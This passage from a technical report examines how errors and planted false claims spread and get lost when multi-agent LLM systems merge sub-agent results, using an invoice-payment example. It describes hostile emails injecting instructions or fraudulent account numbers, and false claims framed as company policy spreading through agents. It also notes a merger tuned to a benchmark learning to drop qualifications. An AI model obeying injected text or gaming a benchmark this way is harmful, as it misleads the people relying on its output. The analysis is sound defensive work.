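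Rewarding a merger is difficult because the final result also depends on the sub-agents, so a merger that correctly combines bad returns can still receive a poor reward. Zhang suggests a more direct signal, such as whether the merged text contains the fact needed for the next step. Mergers can also learn to copy returns word for word, which looks like progress but adds nothing. Context-Folding's adjustment is meant to discourage this copying.

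Both methods combine the sub-agents' results by having a model summarise them. Zhang found no trained merger that explicitly represents how uncertain each sub-agent's claims are. One may exist elsewhere, since the search covered only 84 works up to May 2026, chosen by one researcher. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that trained aggregators for mathematics and coding, but leave training them for long agent tasks to future research.

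### What a merger can check

A merger can compare sub-agents' results without any tools, but it often can't tell which one is wrong. Suppose the reader reports €6,000 for invoice 31 and €5,000 for invoice 32. The merger can see that the sum exceeds the order's total by €1,000. The reader may have misread an amount, or the supplier may have billed too much, and the only way to find out is to check the emails.

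| What the merger can use | What it can find out | What enters its context |
|---|---|---|
| The returns | The sum is €1,000 too high | Values in fixed fields |
| The reader's log | Whether the reader copied the amounts correctly | The text of the emails |
| The mailbox | The same, and whether the supplier has sent a correction since | The text of the emails |
| A second reader's return | Whether another reading gives the same amounts | Values in fixed fields |

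AggAgent's tools only read stored logs, so it can't send a message, run code or search the web. It can check whether an agent reported its sources accurately, but it can't find a decisive page that no agent opened.

Read-only access to logs is still risky when the logs contain untrusted content. When Lee and colleagues hid the agents' reasoning and left only their tool calls and results, average scores fell by 2.8, 1.3 and 0.03 points for the three models, so most of the logs' value was in the tool results. For the invoice reader, those results are the untrusted emails.

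Guan and colleagues give an agent the original messages from agents two or more steps back, as well as the latest one, so it can check whether an intermediary changed anything. In the invoice system, the drafter would see the reader's output alongside the merger's list. That could expose a copying error by the merger, but it would also send the reader's output directly to the agent with the payment tool. The fixed fields would then be the only protection against hidden instructions.

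The last option in the table resembles the verifiers that Deng and colleagues use, which run their own searches to check a proposed answer. A second reader can open invoice 32 and return only the amount, which gives the merger new evidence without showing it the email. An ordinary program can do a similar check if the reader supplies a quotation with each amount. The program searches the email for the quotation, checks that the quotation contains the amount, and returns only "found" or "not found" to the merger. It also keeps the quotation as provenance, a record of which source and sub-agent a claim came from. The clerk can consult this record before releasing the payment.

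## How errors travel from sub-agents to the final result

Suppose the reader makes one mistake when copying Invoice 5, which is for €1,250 on an order worth €1,300. The effect on the payment depends on the mistake and on how the merger handles it.

| Reader's mistake | What the merger does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Returns €1,520 | Copies the amount | The company overpays by €270 |
| Returns €1,520 | Never lists more than the order's total | The company overpays by €50 |
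| Returns €1,520 | Asks the clerk about any amount above the order's total | The clerk opens the email and corrects the amount |
| Returns €1,205 | Makes the same check and finds nothing wrong | The company underpays by €45 |
| Returns the order number of invoice 6 | Adds the two invoices together, finds the sum too high and asks the clerk about both | Two payments are late |

The second merger weakens the error and the third corrects it, but the check that catches €1,520 misses €1,205. In the last row, one wrong order number delays two payments, although the reader copied both amounts correctly.

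### A simple model of failure

Suppose a task has *n* subtasks, each sub-agent makes an error with probability *p*, and the merger catches and corrects a share *d* of the errors. An error then gets past the merger with probability *p*(1 − *d*), so each part is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *d*). If the parts are independent and the result needs all of them, the whole fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

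If a task has ten subtasks, each with a 5 per cent error rate, the whole task fails 40.1 per cent of the time without checking. If checking at the merge step catches three quarters of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors per subtask, *p*(1 − *d*), falls to 1.25 per cent and the failure rate of the whole task falls to 11.8 per cent.

| Share of errors the merger catches | Failure rate, 10 subtasks | Failure rate, 40 subtasks |
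|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 87.1% |
| Half | 22.4% | 63.7% |
| Three quarters | 11.8% | 39.5% |
| Nine tenths | 4.9% | 18.2% |

Forty subtasks with a fairly good merger fail about as often as ten with no checking. The merger would have to catch 98 per cent of the errors to bring the failure rate for ten subtasks down to 1 per cent. When failures are rare, the failure rate is approximately *np*(1 − *d*), so halving the number of subtasks helps about as much as halving the error rate.

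### Where the model breaks

Sub-agents often make errors for the same reason, such as a mistake in a shared brief, which makes failures of the combined result rarer but larger and harder to catch. If ten sub-agents are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the combined result contains an error 40.1 per cent of the time. In the extreme case where all ten are right or wrong together, that falls to 5 per cent, but every part is wrong when the result fails, and a merger that checks for disagreement will find none.

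The merger may also fail on the same cases as the sub-agents. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, considers an agent that errs with probability *p* and a checker that misses errors with probability *q*. Both fail together with probability

*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. If *ρ* is zero, this is just *pq*, as in the simple model. With *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.25 and a correlation of 0.3, it rises from 1.25 to 4.1 per cent. The merger then catches only about 18 per cent of the errors instead of 75, and ten subtasks fail 34.1 per cent of the time. A merger that runs on the same model as the sub-agents, or relies on the same faulty source, could easily lose much of its value in this way.

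The formula also does not account for false alarms, in which the merger rejects a correct return. A merger that rejected every return would catch every error but have nothing left to combine. The formula also leaves out cases where the merger damages correct returns.

For the invoices, the expected number of wrong entries is a better measure, since most payments don't depend on each other. At the same error rate, a merger that catches three quarters of the errors reduces this number from 2 to 0.5 per batch of 40.

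### Predicting how far an error will travel

In many systems, sub-agents read each other's output, and each may repeat an error, drop it or build on it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a method that measures how individual agents respond to errors and uses the measurements to predict the effect on the final output.

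The measurements come from pairs of runs in which a system answers the same question, once normally and once with an inserted error, such as a changed date. The model and workflow stay the same. The normal run doesn't have to be right, because only the difference between the two runs matters. A scoring model compares what each agent received in the two runs, then what each agent wrote. It rates each difference from 0 to 1 on four counts: factual errors, hallucinations (claims without support), faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task.

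Yu and colleagues then fit two maps for each agent:

*x*(in) = *A* × *f*

*x*(out) = *M* × *x*(in)

Here *f* lists the differences that reach the agent from the inserted error and from the agents it reads. The matrix *A* combines these into a difference in the agent's input, and the matrix *M* maps that to a difference in its output. Both matrices have non-negative weights, which Yu and colleagues estimate by regression. Keeping the matrices separate helps distinguish an agent that handles errors badly from one that receives many of them.

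REPA predicts a new case from the workflow and the measured difference at the point where the error enters. It goes through the agents in order, using each one's predicted output to calculate the next one's input. It multiplies the maps along a single path and adds the contributions of paths where they meet.

A version with one count instead of four shows the arithmetic. Suppose the invoice reader passes on 0.9 of any difference in its input, the merger gives the reader's return a weight of 0.5 and passes on 0.4 of the result, and the drafter copies the merger's list exactly. An error that changes the reader's input by 0.8 then changes the drafts by

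0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.144

If the order checker received the same error and had the same weights, a second path would contribute another 0.144 and double the effect.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. They used three open Qwen models in six workflows, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. They compared REPA with a direct regression that predicted the final difference from the inserted error without modelling the agents in between.

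| | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, REPA | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Rank correlation, direct regression | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Average error, REPA | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Average error, direct regression | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

REPA's average rank correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for direct regression. A correlation of 1 would mean that it ranked every combination of workflow, error and entry point in the right order of severity. But REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of an effect, and its average error was large on a scale from 0 to 1. It can help a designer decide which weakness to fix first, but it doesn't give the probability that a task will fail.

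REPA probably outperforms the direct regression partly because it uses information about where the error entered. The direct regression pooled runs in which every agent received the error with runs in which only one did, with no variable to distinguish them. Separate regressions for the two cases would have been a fairer comparison.

The scores also have a weakness because the scoring model received information about the inserted error, although it was instructed not to treat that information as evidence. In a later check, its ratings agreed well with those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on hallucinations (0.60). That check used a different scoring procedure, so it doesn't validate the scores used to calculate the correlation of 0.84.

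To test more subjects, Yu and colleagues built ErrPropBench-10, which has 150 questions in each of ten settings. Three settings come from existing question sets, including HotpotQA, and seven cover subjects such as DNA, blockchain and the Roman Empire. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For photosynthesis, it ranked the effects well (0.82), but its estimates of their size were off by 0.39 on average.

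A related calculation works backwards to find the agent that caused a problem. It subtracts from each agent's decline the part explained by earlier agents, then picks the agent with the most left over. In a test where the first agent had stopped doing its job, this method identified that agent 77 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. The test was fairly easy because the disabled agent produced only a placeholder saying that no answer was available, whereas a real misreading looks like ordinary work.

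### When every agent receives the same error

When Yu and colleagues put a false fact into the input that all agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they gave the false fact to only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Both figures are averaged over the six workflows. This is the study's clearest experimental result, and it doesn't depend on REPA.

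Without errors, Qwen3.5-122B was the most accurate of the three models in every workflow, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. The workflow made a large difference for Qwen2.5-14B. Its accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent when every agent could read the others' messages, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in a workflow with rounds of feedback.

If only one agent has a false fact, the others can contradict it with the correct version, but if all of them have it, their results agree and the merging step has no conflict to detect. Missing information may also explain some of the larger drop, since an agent that sees only the altered passage may have no way to find the right answer.

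Sub-agents with the same brief can also make the same mistake. Suppose the company splits its 40 invoices among four readers and the brief mistakenly asks for amounts before tax. All 40 amounts will be too low. The check against each order's total only flags amounts that are too high, so it won't catch this, and a second reader with the same brief will confirm every figure.

Narrow permissions can help here because they give the invoice reader and the order checker different sources, so a fraudulent email can change the account number in only one of their results. Comparing the results can then expose the fraud, but not if the orchestrator has copied the new account number from the email into both briefs as background.

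The shared brief is also the most valuable single input to check. Suppose a system has ten sub-agents, an error in the brief lowers accuracy by 20 points, and an error in one sub-agent's own input lowers it by 3. If all 11 inputs are equally likely to contain an error, checking the brief prevents nearly seven times as much expected loss as checking any other input. Together, the ten other inputs still account for 1.5 times as much expected loss as the brief, so checking the brief alone isn't enough.

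### Why some errors spread and others fade

Two studies seem to disagree about what happens as an error passes from agent to agent. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that one false claim usually spreads to every agent, while *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that later agents make fewer unsupported claims than earlier ones.

Xie and colleagues put an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of six common agent frameworks, every agent had repeated the notice or relied on it in its output by the end, even though some of these systems included a reviewer.

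In the two frameworks with a central manager, a false claim reached every agent if it started with the manager. If it started with a worker, it reached only 15.9 per cent of the agents in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph. In the invoice system, the orchestrator is most like the manager, because it writes every brief.

Wording also mattered in another test, where the false claim arrived in an ordinary message instead of the instructions. When the message simply stated the claim, it rarely affected the final output, although in one setting it did in 46.7 per cent of runs. When the message presented the claim as company policy, it affected the output in 85 to 100 per cent of runs in five frameworks and 32 to 52 per cent in CrewAI. Agents apparently adopted the claim because it seemed to come from someone with authority.

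Xie and colleagues model this spread like an infection. An agent that has adopted the claim passes it to a reader with probability *β* in each round, and an agent drops the claim with probability *δ*. A small error grows at first if

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*

where *ρ*(*A*) is the spectral radius of the matrix that records which agents read which others. If every agent reads three others, it equals 3. The fitted values of *δ* were at most 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it.

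This condition is of little use for the invoice system. When messages travel only forwards, *ρ*(*A*) is zero and the condition can't hold, even though a wrong value can still reach every later agent. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

They also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. Corrections at step 2 of a workflow came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 at step 6. These figures show that later corrections require more cleanup, which is almost inevitable, but they don't show that later corrections fail more often.

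Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general subjects, without planting any errors. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into separate claims and scored how well reference facts and a judge model supported each one. In the three-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, where lower is better, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

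Following individual claims from one agent to the next helps to explain both changes:

| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 35.2% |
| Kept an error | 21.3% |
| Made an error less serious | 19.4% |
| Deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| Made an error worse | 7.3% |
| Spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Changed the meaning in another way | 1.6% |

Some of the improvement therefore came from leaving things out. Omissions may do little harm in an essay, but a supplier left off a list of payments doesn't get paid.

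The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the agents ran on different models. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. GPT-5.3's overall score exactly matches the average for first agents, and Llama's matches the average for third agents. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 could therefore reflect differences between the models as well as the benefit of revision.

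Running the models in different orders helps separate the effect of revision from that of model choice. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, which suggests that revision accounts for a little over half of the fall in accuracy. Chains ending with GPT-5.3 were also slightly more accurate than those ending with Llama, so the choice of model may account for part of the fall.

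The two studies are easier to reconcile given the information available to the agents. A model has often learned enough about DNA or climate change to recognise a mistake in another model's answer, but it can't determine from its training whether a particular project has moved to a new data source. It can't verify the bank account in invoice 17 that way either, so having more agents read the invoice probably wouldn't help unless one of them could check another source.

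### Stopping an error between agents

Xie and colleagues propose software that examines every message before the next agent receives it. A model splits the message into individual claims, and the software compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on claims that follow from the record, but blocks those that contradict it and sends them back with the conflicting evidence. When the record neither supports nor contradicts some claims, the software can pass them on with a warning, check only those from influential agents, or check all of them.

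| Defence | Final output free of the false claim | Usable output free of the claim | Tokens per such output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Pass on unknown claims with a warning | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Check those from influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Check all unknown claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

These are averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. The worst single result was 58.3 per cent, for the fastest version in LangGraph when the claim looked like company policy. The checks relied on a knowledge base the researchers built themselves, so they might work less well where nobody has collected the relevant facts.

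Detecting errors without blocking them made little difference. When Xie and colleagues kept the detection but removed the blocking, only 3.1 per cent of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence. Blocking whole messages or transfers between agents often stopped the work altogether. Two existing defences that did this kept the claim out of the final output in 79 and 76 per cent of runs, but produced a usable result without it in only 11 and 16 per cent.

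In the invoice system, this software would read what the reader and the checker return. It would need no payment tool, but it would control what reaches the merger. A hostile email could also target the model that splits messages into claims. For account numbers, a simple comparison with the order records gives the same protection without another model.

Yu and colleagues instead try to repair the agent that matters most, which they choose using REPA's estimates. Giving relevant documents to that agent alone raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over a system without documents and used 16 per cent more tokens. Giving them to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens in total. Accuracy was about the same either way for the two newer models, but Qwen2.5-14B was noticeably more accurate when every agent had the documents.

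### Errors in systems that act

Most of this evidence comes from agents that answer questions. Yu and colleagues tested three open models from one family, two of them small, without tools. Jamshidi and colleagues included larger models, also without tools. They planned chains of five and seven agents and tests with planted errors, but report no results for either. Stronger models may correct more errors, although the losses of Qwen3.5-122B suggest that this won't help much when the shared input is wrong.

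An agent with tools can also spread an error by changing the records that other agents read. Suppose the merger lists €1,520 for invoice 5 and the clerk releases the payment. The company's records now show that it has paid €1,520 on an order worth €1,300. A month later, the supplier correctly bills the remaining €50. The order checker accurately reports the amount already paid, and the merger rejects the invoice because the order appears to be overpaid. The reader's mistake caused this rejection through the payment records, the source the company trusts most, and no message between the agents would show where the error came from.

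## What goes wrong when results are combined

Merging can introduce errors even when the sub-agents have done their work correctly. Suppose the reader copies every amount correctly and the order checker reports the hold on invoice 23's supplier. If the merger leaves the hold out of its list, the company may still pay the invoice.

Arguments for dividing a task sometimes assume such faults away. *Orchestra-o1* (2026), which describes a system for tasks that mix text, images, audio and video, includes a proof that specialised agents can beat one general agent. The proof assumes that the main agent combines the returned evidence without losing anything relevant to the answer. Let *H*₁ be the uncertainty about the right answer that remains after a single agent has read its evidence, *H*₂ the uncertainty that remains given all the sub-agents' returns, and *ℓ* the uncertainty that the merge step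 adds by losing information. The team does better only if

*H*₁ − *H*₂ > *ℓ*

and the proof sets *ℓ* to zero. Suppose a single agent would have 0.5 bits of uncertainty left about whether to pay an invoice, and the returns together leave 0.1. A merger that loses more than 0.4 bits then makes the team worse than the single agent.

### A constraint that only one branch holds

Only the checker's return includes the hold on invoice 23. The details in both returns (the supplier, the order number and the amount) suggest an ordinary payment. A model that combines the returns into one list may keep only these shared details and leave out the hold.

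*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents lose a planted identifier in this way. It has 900 tasks from software engineering, data engineering and DevOps (deploying and running software). In 232 of them, the first agent receives a unique string such as `DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5`, and a program searches the later agents' output for it. The score is how far the string travelled, so 100 per cent means it reached the last layer of agents.

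The tasks use five communication structures. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a branching tree, one agent's output goes to several others. In a converging graph, branches meet at an agent that combines them. In a fully connected system, all agents read each other's messages. The custom structures contain loops.

| Structure | GPT 4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
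|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 75.9% | 83.9% | 97.4% | 48.3% |
| Branching tree | 77.4% | 76.1% | 91.1% | 49.3% |
| Converging graph | 49.4% | 64.4% | 81.7% | 20.7% |
| Custom, with loops | 96.2% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The converging graph did worst with every model. The fully connected systems did best because no agent had to relay the identifier for the others to see it. Structure explained between 7 per cent (Qwen) and 40 per cent (Llama) of the variation in scores.

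Mazumder and colleagues also looked at single steps, counting how often one agent's output contained the identifier and the next agent's didn't.

| Model | Lost per step, chain | Lost per step, converging graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 16% of 85 | 33% of 45 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% of 86 | 27% of 56 | 3.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 3% of 96 | 16% of 64 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% of 67 | 65% of 37 | 1.6 |

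The ratios of 1.6 to 5.0 cover every step in the converging tasks, not only the steps into the merge. The highest ratio is based on very few cases, since Qwen's percentages correspond to three losses in chains and ten in converging graphs.

Across the four models, the identifier failed to reach the end of a converging graph in 90 runs, and the merge caused about half of these failures. In 47 runs, the merging agent received the identifier but left it out. In 22, the identifier never reached the merging agent, nearly always because the first agent hadn't repeated it in any message. In the other 21, the merging agent kept it but a later agent dropped it.

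An agent that merges other agents' results can omit a constraint they report, even one labeled as critical. In one of the 47 cases, three agents report to a fourth, which plans a data pipeline. One of the three passes on a rule that the company must keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. The plan covers the software, hosting and processor load, but not the rule. In another case, an agent reports a restriction on where software images may come from and labels it a "Critical Security Constraint", but the merging agent writes a complete deployment file without it.

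These results come from four fairly small models, and larger ones may lose less, as Qwen did compared with Llama. To match how real systems are built, Mazumder and colleagues designed each task together with its structure, so no task ran under two structures. They balanced the structures for subject and difficulty, but tasks that call for a merge may still be harder in other ways. They also didn't check whether losing an identifier made the final result worse.

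Exact matching can also miss an agent that follows a rule without repeating its label. Mazumder and colleagues looked for paraphrases in the 47 cases and found that the identifiers and merged outputs shared no words. However, their word count seems to treat a hyphenated identifier as a single word. They attribute partial matches to ordinary words such as "registry", which also occur in the identifiers, so a paraphrase could probably have scored zero too. The two cases described above are more convincing because the rule itself was missing.

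A tendency to drop claims that only one branch reports could also help by filtering out false ones. In 226 tasks, Mazumder and colleagues planted a false statement with one agent and counted how many later responses treated it as true. The converging graph had the lowest rate of the five structures for every model. With GPT 4.1 mini, for example, the rate was 7.1 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent in chains. The differences between structures were statistically significant only for Llama, but they fit the idea that mergers discard one-branch claims whether or not they are true. Such a merger might ignore both a fraudulent account number and a genuine hold if only one branch reported each.

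The simplest remedy is to require a hold status in every row of the merged list. An ordinary program copies the status from the checker's return, so the merger can't leave it out. The program can also compare the number of holds, and it stops the batch if the checker reported one and the merged list contains none.

A second remedy is to repeat the constraint in the merger's own instructions. Mazumder and colleagues propose repeating constraints at merges but leave testing this to future work. Another part of their benchmark gives some indirect support. When an agent had a rule in its own instructions and other agents invited it to break the rule, it did so in only 0.9 to 10.1 per cent of its turns, depending on the model. These figures aren't directly comparable with the losses of 16 to 65 per cent per step, because obeying a rule isn't the same as passing on an identifier. Still, they suggest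 that a rule is less likely to be lost if it is in the merger's instructions than if it is only in one of the results the merger reads.

### Conflicting returns

For invoice 17, the merger has two account numbers, one from the email and one from the order records. If it keeps the most recent value, a sensible rule for a delivery date or a phone number, it will use the one from the email.

Mazumder and colleagues open their paper with a similar conflict. A configuration agent passes on the name of a verified software image, while a security auditor working from different information names another. The agent that combines their work writes a valid deployment file that passes every check on the outcome but omits the verified image. It had received both names as ordinary text, with nothing to give one more authority than the other.

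Checking the answer again doesn't necessarily help. *DynaFlow* (2026), which trains a main agent to coordinate sub-agents, analysed failures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In some of these failures, the system reached a correct intermediate result, then lost or overrode it during verification or the final synthesis. Similarly, the aggregator that searched the logs of eight attempts usually had the right evidence when it failed.

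Giving each field one owner settles many conflicts in advance. But if the sources disagree about an account, the merger needs a third option, "conflict", which sends both values to the clerk instead of choosing between them.

This only works if the source of each value is recorded reliably. Software should attach the source when a tool returns the data, because a model might name the wrong one. A hostile email could also contain the sentence "account confirmed against order records", and a sub-agent that summarises the email might repeat it.

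### A correct minority overruled

When several agents answer the same question, the combined result may follow the majority even when another agent is right. Pitre, Hou and colleagues studied this in debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). Teams, usually of three, five or seven agents, answered questions about medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects, or wrote code. In most of the experiments, the agents first answered independently, then read each other's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they didn't agree, a moderator chose the final answer.

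The researchers ran 7,300 debates, of which 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. They analysed the 3,211 of these that had lasted more than one round. A separate analysis of how majorities changed included successful debates as well:

| | Share of debates |
|---|---|
| First majority wrong, final answer wrong | 40.6% |
| First majority right, final answer right | 35.0% |
| First majority wrong, final answer right | 20.7% |
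| First majority right, final answer wrong | 3.6% |

A wrong majority recovered about a third of the time. Correct minorities prevailed slightly less often, in roughly three cases out of ten. They changed the final answer in 5.8 per cent of debates and failed to change it in 13.5 per cent. On the ethics questions, they prevailed in about one case out of 16.

Going from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, and it made the group more likely to overrule a correct minority. Adding a supervisor made agents switch back and forth less often, but the failure rate stayed about the same. Agents also became more confident over time even when they were wrong, so Pitre and colleagues advise against using confidence alone to decide which agent to trust.

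Access to evidence made the largest difference. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, letting the agents look up passages (retrieval) cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. The comparison used the same questions with and without retrieval, so the effect is probably real. But the questions were written to be answered from documents, and agents without retrieval had to rely on what they had learned in training. The reduction could be much smaller for tasks where agents already have most of the facts.

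Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 per cent. Agents failed to recover from an error in 37 per cent of successful debates and 94 per cent of failed ones. They conclude that success depends on whether agents correct their mistakes, not on whether they make any.

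That conclusion is plausible, but these figures overstate the evidence for it. A debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition. Also, the model that labelled the failed debates was told they had failed and asked to explain why, whereas the one that labelled the successful debates wasn't told the outcome. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge this difference and interpret only the large gaps.

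Those studies looked at debates, where every agent has an opinion on the same question and a lone dissenter is often wrong. When developers divide a task by permission, it is normal for only one sub-agent to report a fact, because only that one can see it. Suppose a model polls the company's three invoice readers and one order checker on whether to pay invoice 23. The readers vote yes because they have seen a valid invoice, and the checker votes no because the supplier is on hold. A majority vote would approve the payment.

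To avoid this, the merger should count an answer only if the sub-agent had access to the relevant evidence. The three readers can't see hold status, so their answers are excluded and the vote on the hold is one to nil. An ordinary program can apply this rule because the permission scopes already list what each sub-agent can read.

### Records joined on the wrong key

A join can match two correct entries that don't belong together. This is harder to notice than a failed match, because the merged row looks complete.

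If the company numbers its orders consecutively and the 39 open ones are 4101 to 4139, a number with a misread last digit belongs to another open order 97 per cent of the time, and the merger matches the invoice to the wrong order. With randomly chosen four-digit numbers, a misread number would almost never match an open order, so the merger would report an invoice without an order.

The remedy is to join on both the supplier and the order number. A misread number then produces a false match only if it is the number of another order from the same supplier. Checking the total will catch some of these false matches, but not when the two orders are for similar amounts.

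When sub-agents return prose, the orchestrator has to work out how their results fit together. *MULTILOOP* (Gottesman, Yona and colleagues, 2026) studies an orchestrator that answers difficult research questions from DeepSearchQA. It sends questions to several sub-agents at once and receives only their final answers. In one of the paper's seven types of error, an agent has correct intermediate results but doesn't connect them properly. For example, it may fail to join data from separate sub-agents into one table or to resolve a conflict between sources. In a related type of error, an agent finds the right source but uses figures for the wrong year or at the wrong level of detail, which could easily lead to a bad join later.

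Gottesman and colleagues then gave a coding agent the records of failed runs and let it rewrite the system ten times. Accuracy on 890 test questions rose from 67.3 to 71.9 per cent. A single agent with the same tools scored 68.7 per cent before any rewriting, and its confidence interval overlaps with the improved system's. The improved system also took 250 sub-agent steps per question instead of 152, which could account for part of the gain.

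Errors in connecting results became less common, but poor delegation persisted. The error counts are only a rough guide because they come from the ten questions used for the rewriting. The coding agent could have changed the format of sub-agents' results, but it mostly edited prompts and added a tool for downloading files, so the experiment doesn't show whether required fields in the results would have prevented errors in connecting them.

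One of its edits would be harmful in the invoice system. This edit restricted the orchestrator to the exact answer, without explanations or context, and Gottesman and colleagues credit the best score partly to this stricter format. Short answers score well on the benchmark, but the clerk needs to know that invoice 17's account number has changed. A merger tuned on such a benchmark could learn to remove the qualifications that a payment list should keep.

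### Returns that describe different versions

Two sub-agents can return results that are both correct but inconsistent because the data changed between them. If the checker reads the order records at 8:00 and the purchasing department puts another supplier on hold at 8:05, the merger will combine the invoices with an outdated list. This can matter even when individual records rarely change. If each order has a 0.5 per cent chance of changing in a given hour, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the 39 will change in that hour.

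Researchers have studied this problem mostly in code, where agents start from the same version of a program and each changes it without seeing the others' work. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature in its own workspace. The agents could message each other but couldn't see each other's code. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features.

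Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed both sets of tests in 25 per cent of tasks, about half as often as a single agent that built both features. Reference solutions show that every pair of features can work together. However, the researchers chose features that affect the same code, so the results don't show how well agents would do on work that divides cleanly.

Messages reduced the number of merge conflicts but didn't significantly improve the success rate. Agents that described their plans in their first message had conflicts in 29.4 per cent of runs, compared with 51.5 per cent for the others. In one failed run, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Their changes merged without conflicts but didn't work together.

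Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In another 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and its partner couldn't check because it had no access to that agent's workspace.

The models in this test date from 2025, but newer ones have similar trouble. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), whose tests include Claude Opus 4.8, compares three ways of combining code from agents that worked without knowing about each other:

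| Method | Success, contradictory changes | Success, complementary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Join the two sets of edits | 10% | 51% |
| Merge them with Git | 14% | 54% |
| Let a model reconcile them | 16% | 54% |

Better merging therefore closed very little of the gap, whereas letting one agent finish and hand its work to the next closed most or all of it. With open-weight models, a single hand-off succeeded on 60 per cent of the contradictory changes, compared with 28 per cent for the best parallel arrangement, even with reconciliation.

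*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) isolates the effect of outdated information by running the same tests on each agent's changes separately and then together. In its 12 cases, built around the web framework Django, one agent's code relied on something the other was changing. The changes interfered with each other 97 per cent of the time. An accurate message about the other agent's change prevented 82 per cent of these failures. Because the cases were built to produce this fault, the percentages don't show how common it is in practice. Real agents would also have to write the message themselves. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem, in which agents work on separate parts of the code and their changes are merged in order of dependency.

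The remedy for the order records is simpler. The database gives every record a version number that increases with each change, and the checker returns that number with the data. Just before the drafter creates a payment, a program compares the number with the current one. If the checker read version 6 of an order and the database now has version 7, the program rejects the draft and triggers a new check. This also catches a hold that the purchasing department adds after the merge.

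### A blocked record read as "nothing found"

Suppose the company has restricted access to the order record for invoice 12 because of a legal dispute. Many databases can hide rows from users who lack permission to see them and return the rest without an error. The checker receives 38 orders instead of 39 and reports them accurately. The merger finds no order for invoice 12 and concludes that the company never ordered the goods.

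An empty result can easily mislead a merger. Suppose 95 per cent of invoices have an order, and the checker can't see 10 per cent of the order records. Among invoices for which the checker finds nothing, the share that really have no order is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 34%

About two thirds of the apparently missing orders exist but are hidden from the checker.

When the checker finds nothing, the harm depends on what it was looking for. If it was looking for an order, the company may reject a legitimate invoice, and the supplier will complain. If it was looking for holds but couldn't read the list of them, the company may pay a supplier it shouldn't, and nobody is likely to complain.

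The return should therefore have a status for each record or search, with a fixed response from the merger:

| Status | Meaning | What the merger does |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The checker read the record | Uses the values |
| Not found | The checker could see all the relevant records, and none matched | Treats the order or hold as absent |
| Not permitted | Access rules blocked the record or part of the search | Sends the invoice to the clerk |
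| Not read | The tool failed or the checker ran out of time | Tries again, then sends the invoice to the clerk |

Software should set the status, because a model that receives 38 rows cannot detect that a thirty-ninth was withheld. Either the database has to report that it withheld something, or a trusted program has to compare the number of rows with the known total. "Not found" is justified only when the checker could access everything the search was meant to cover.

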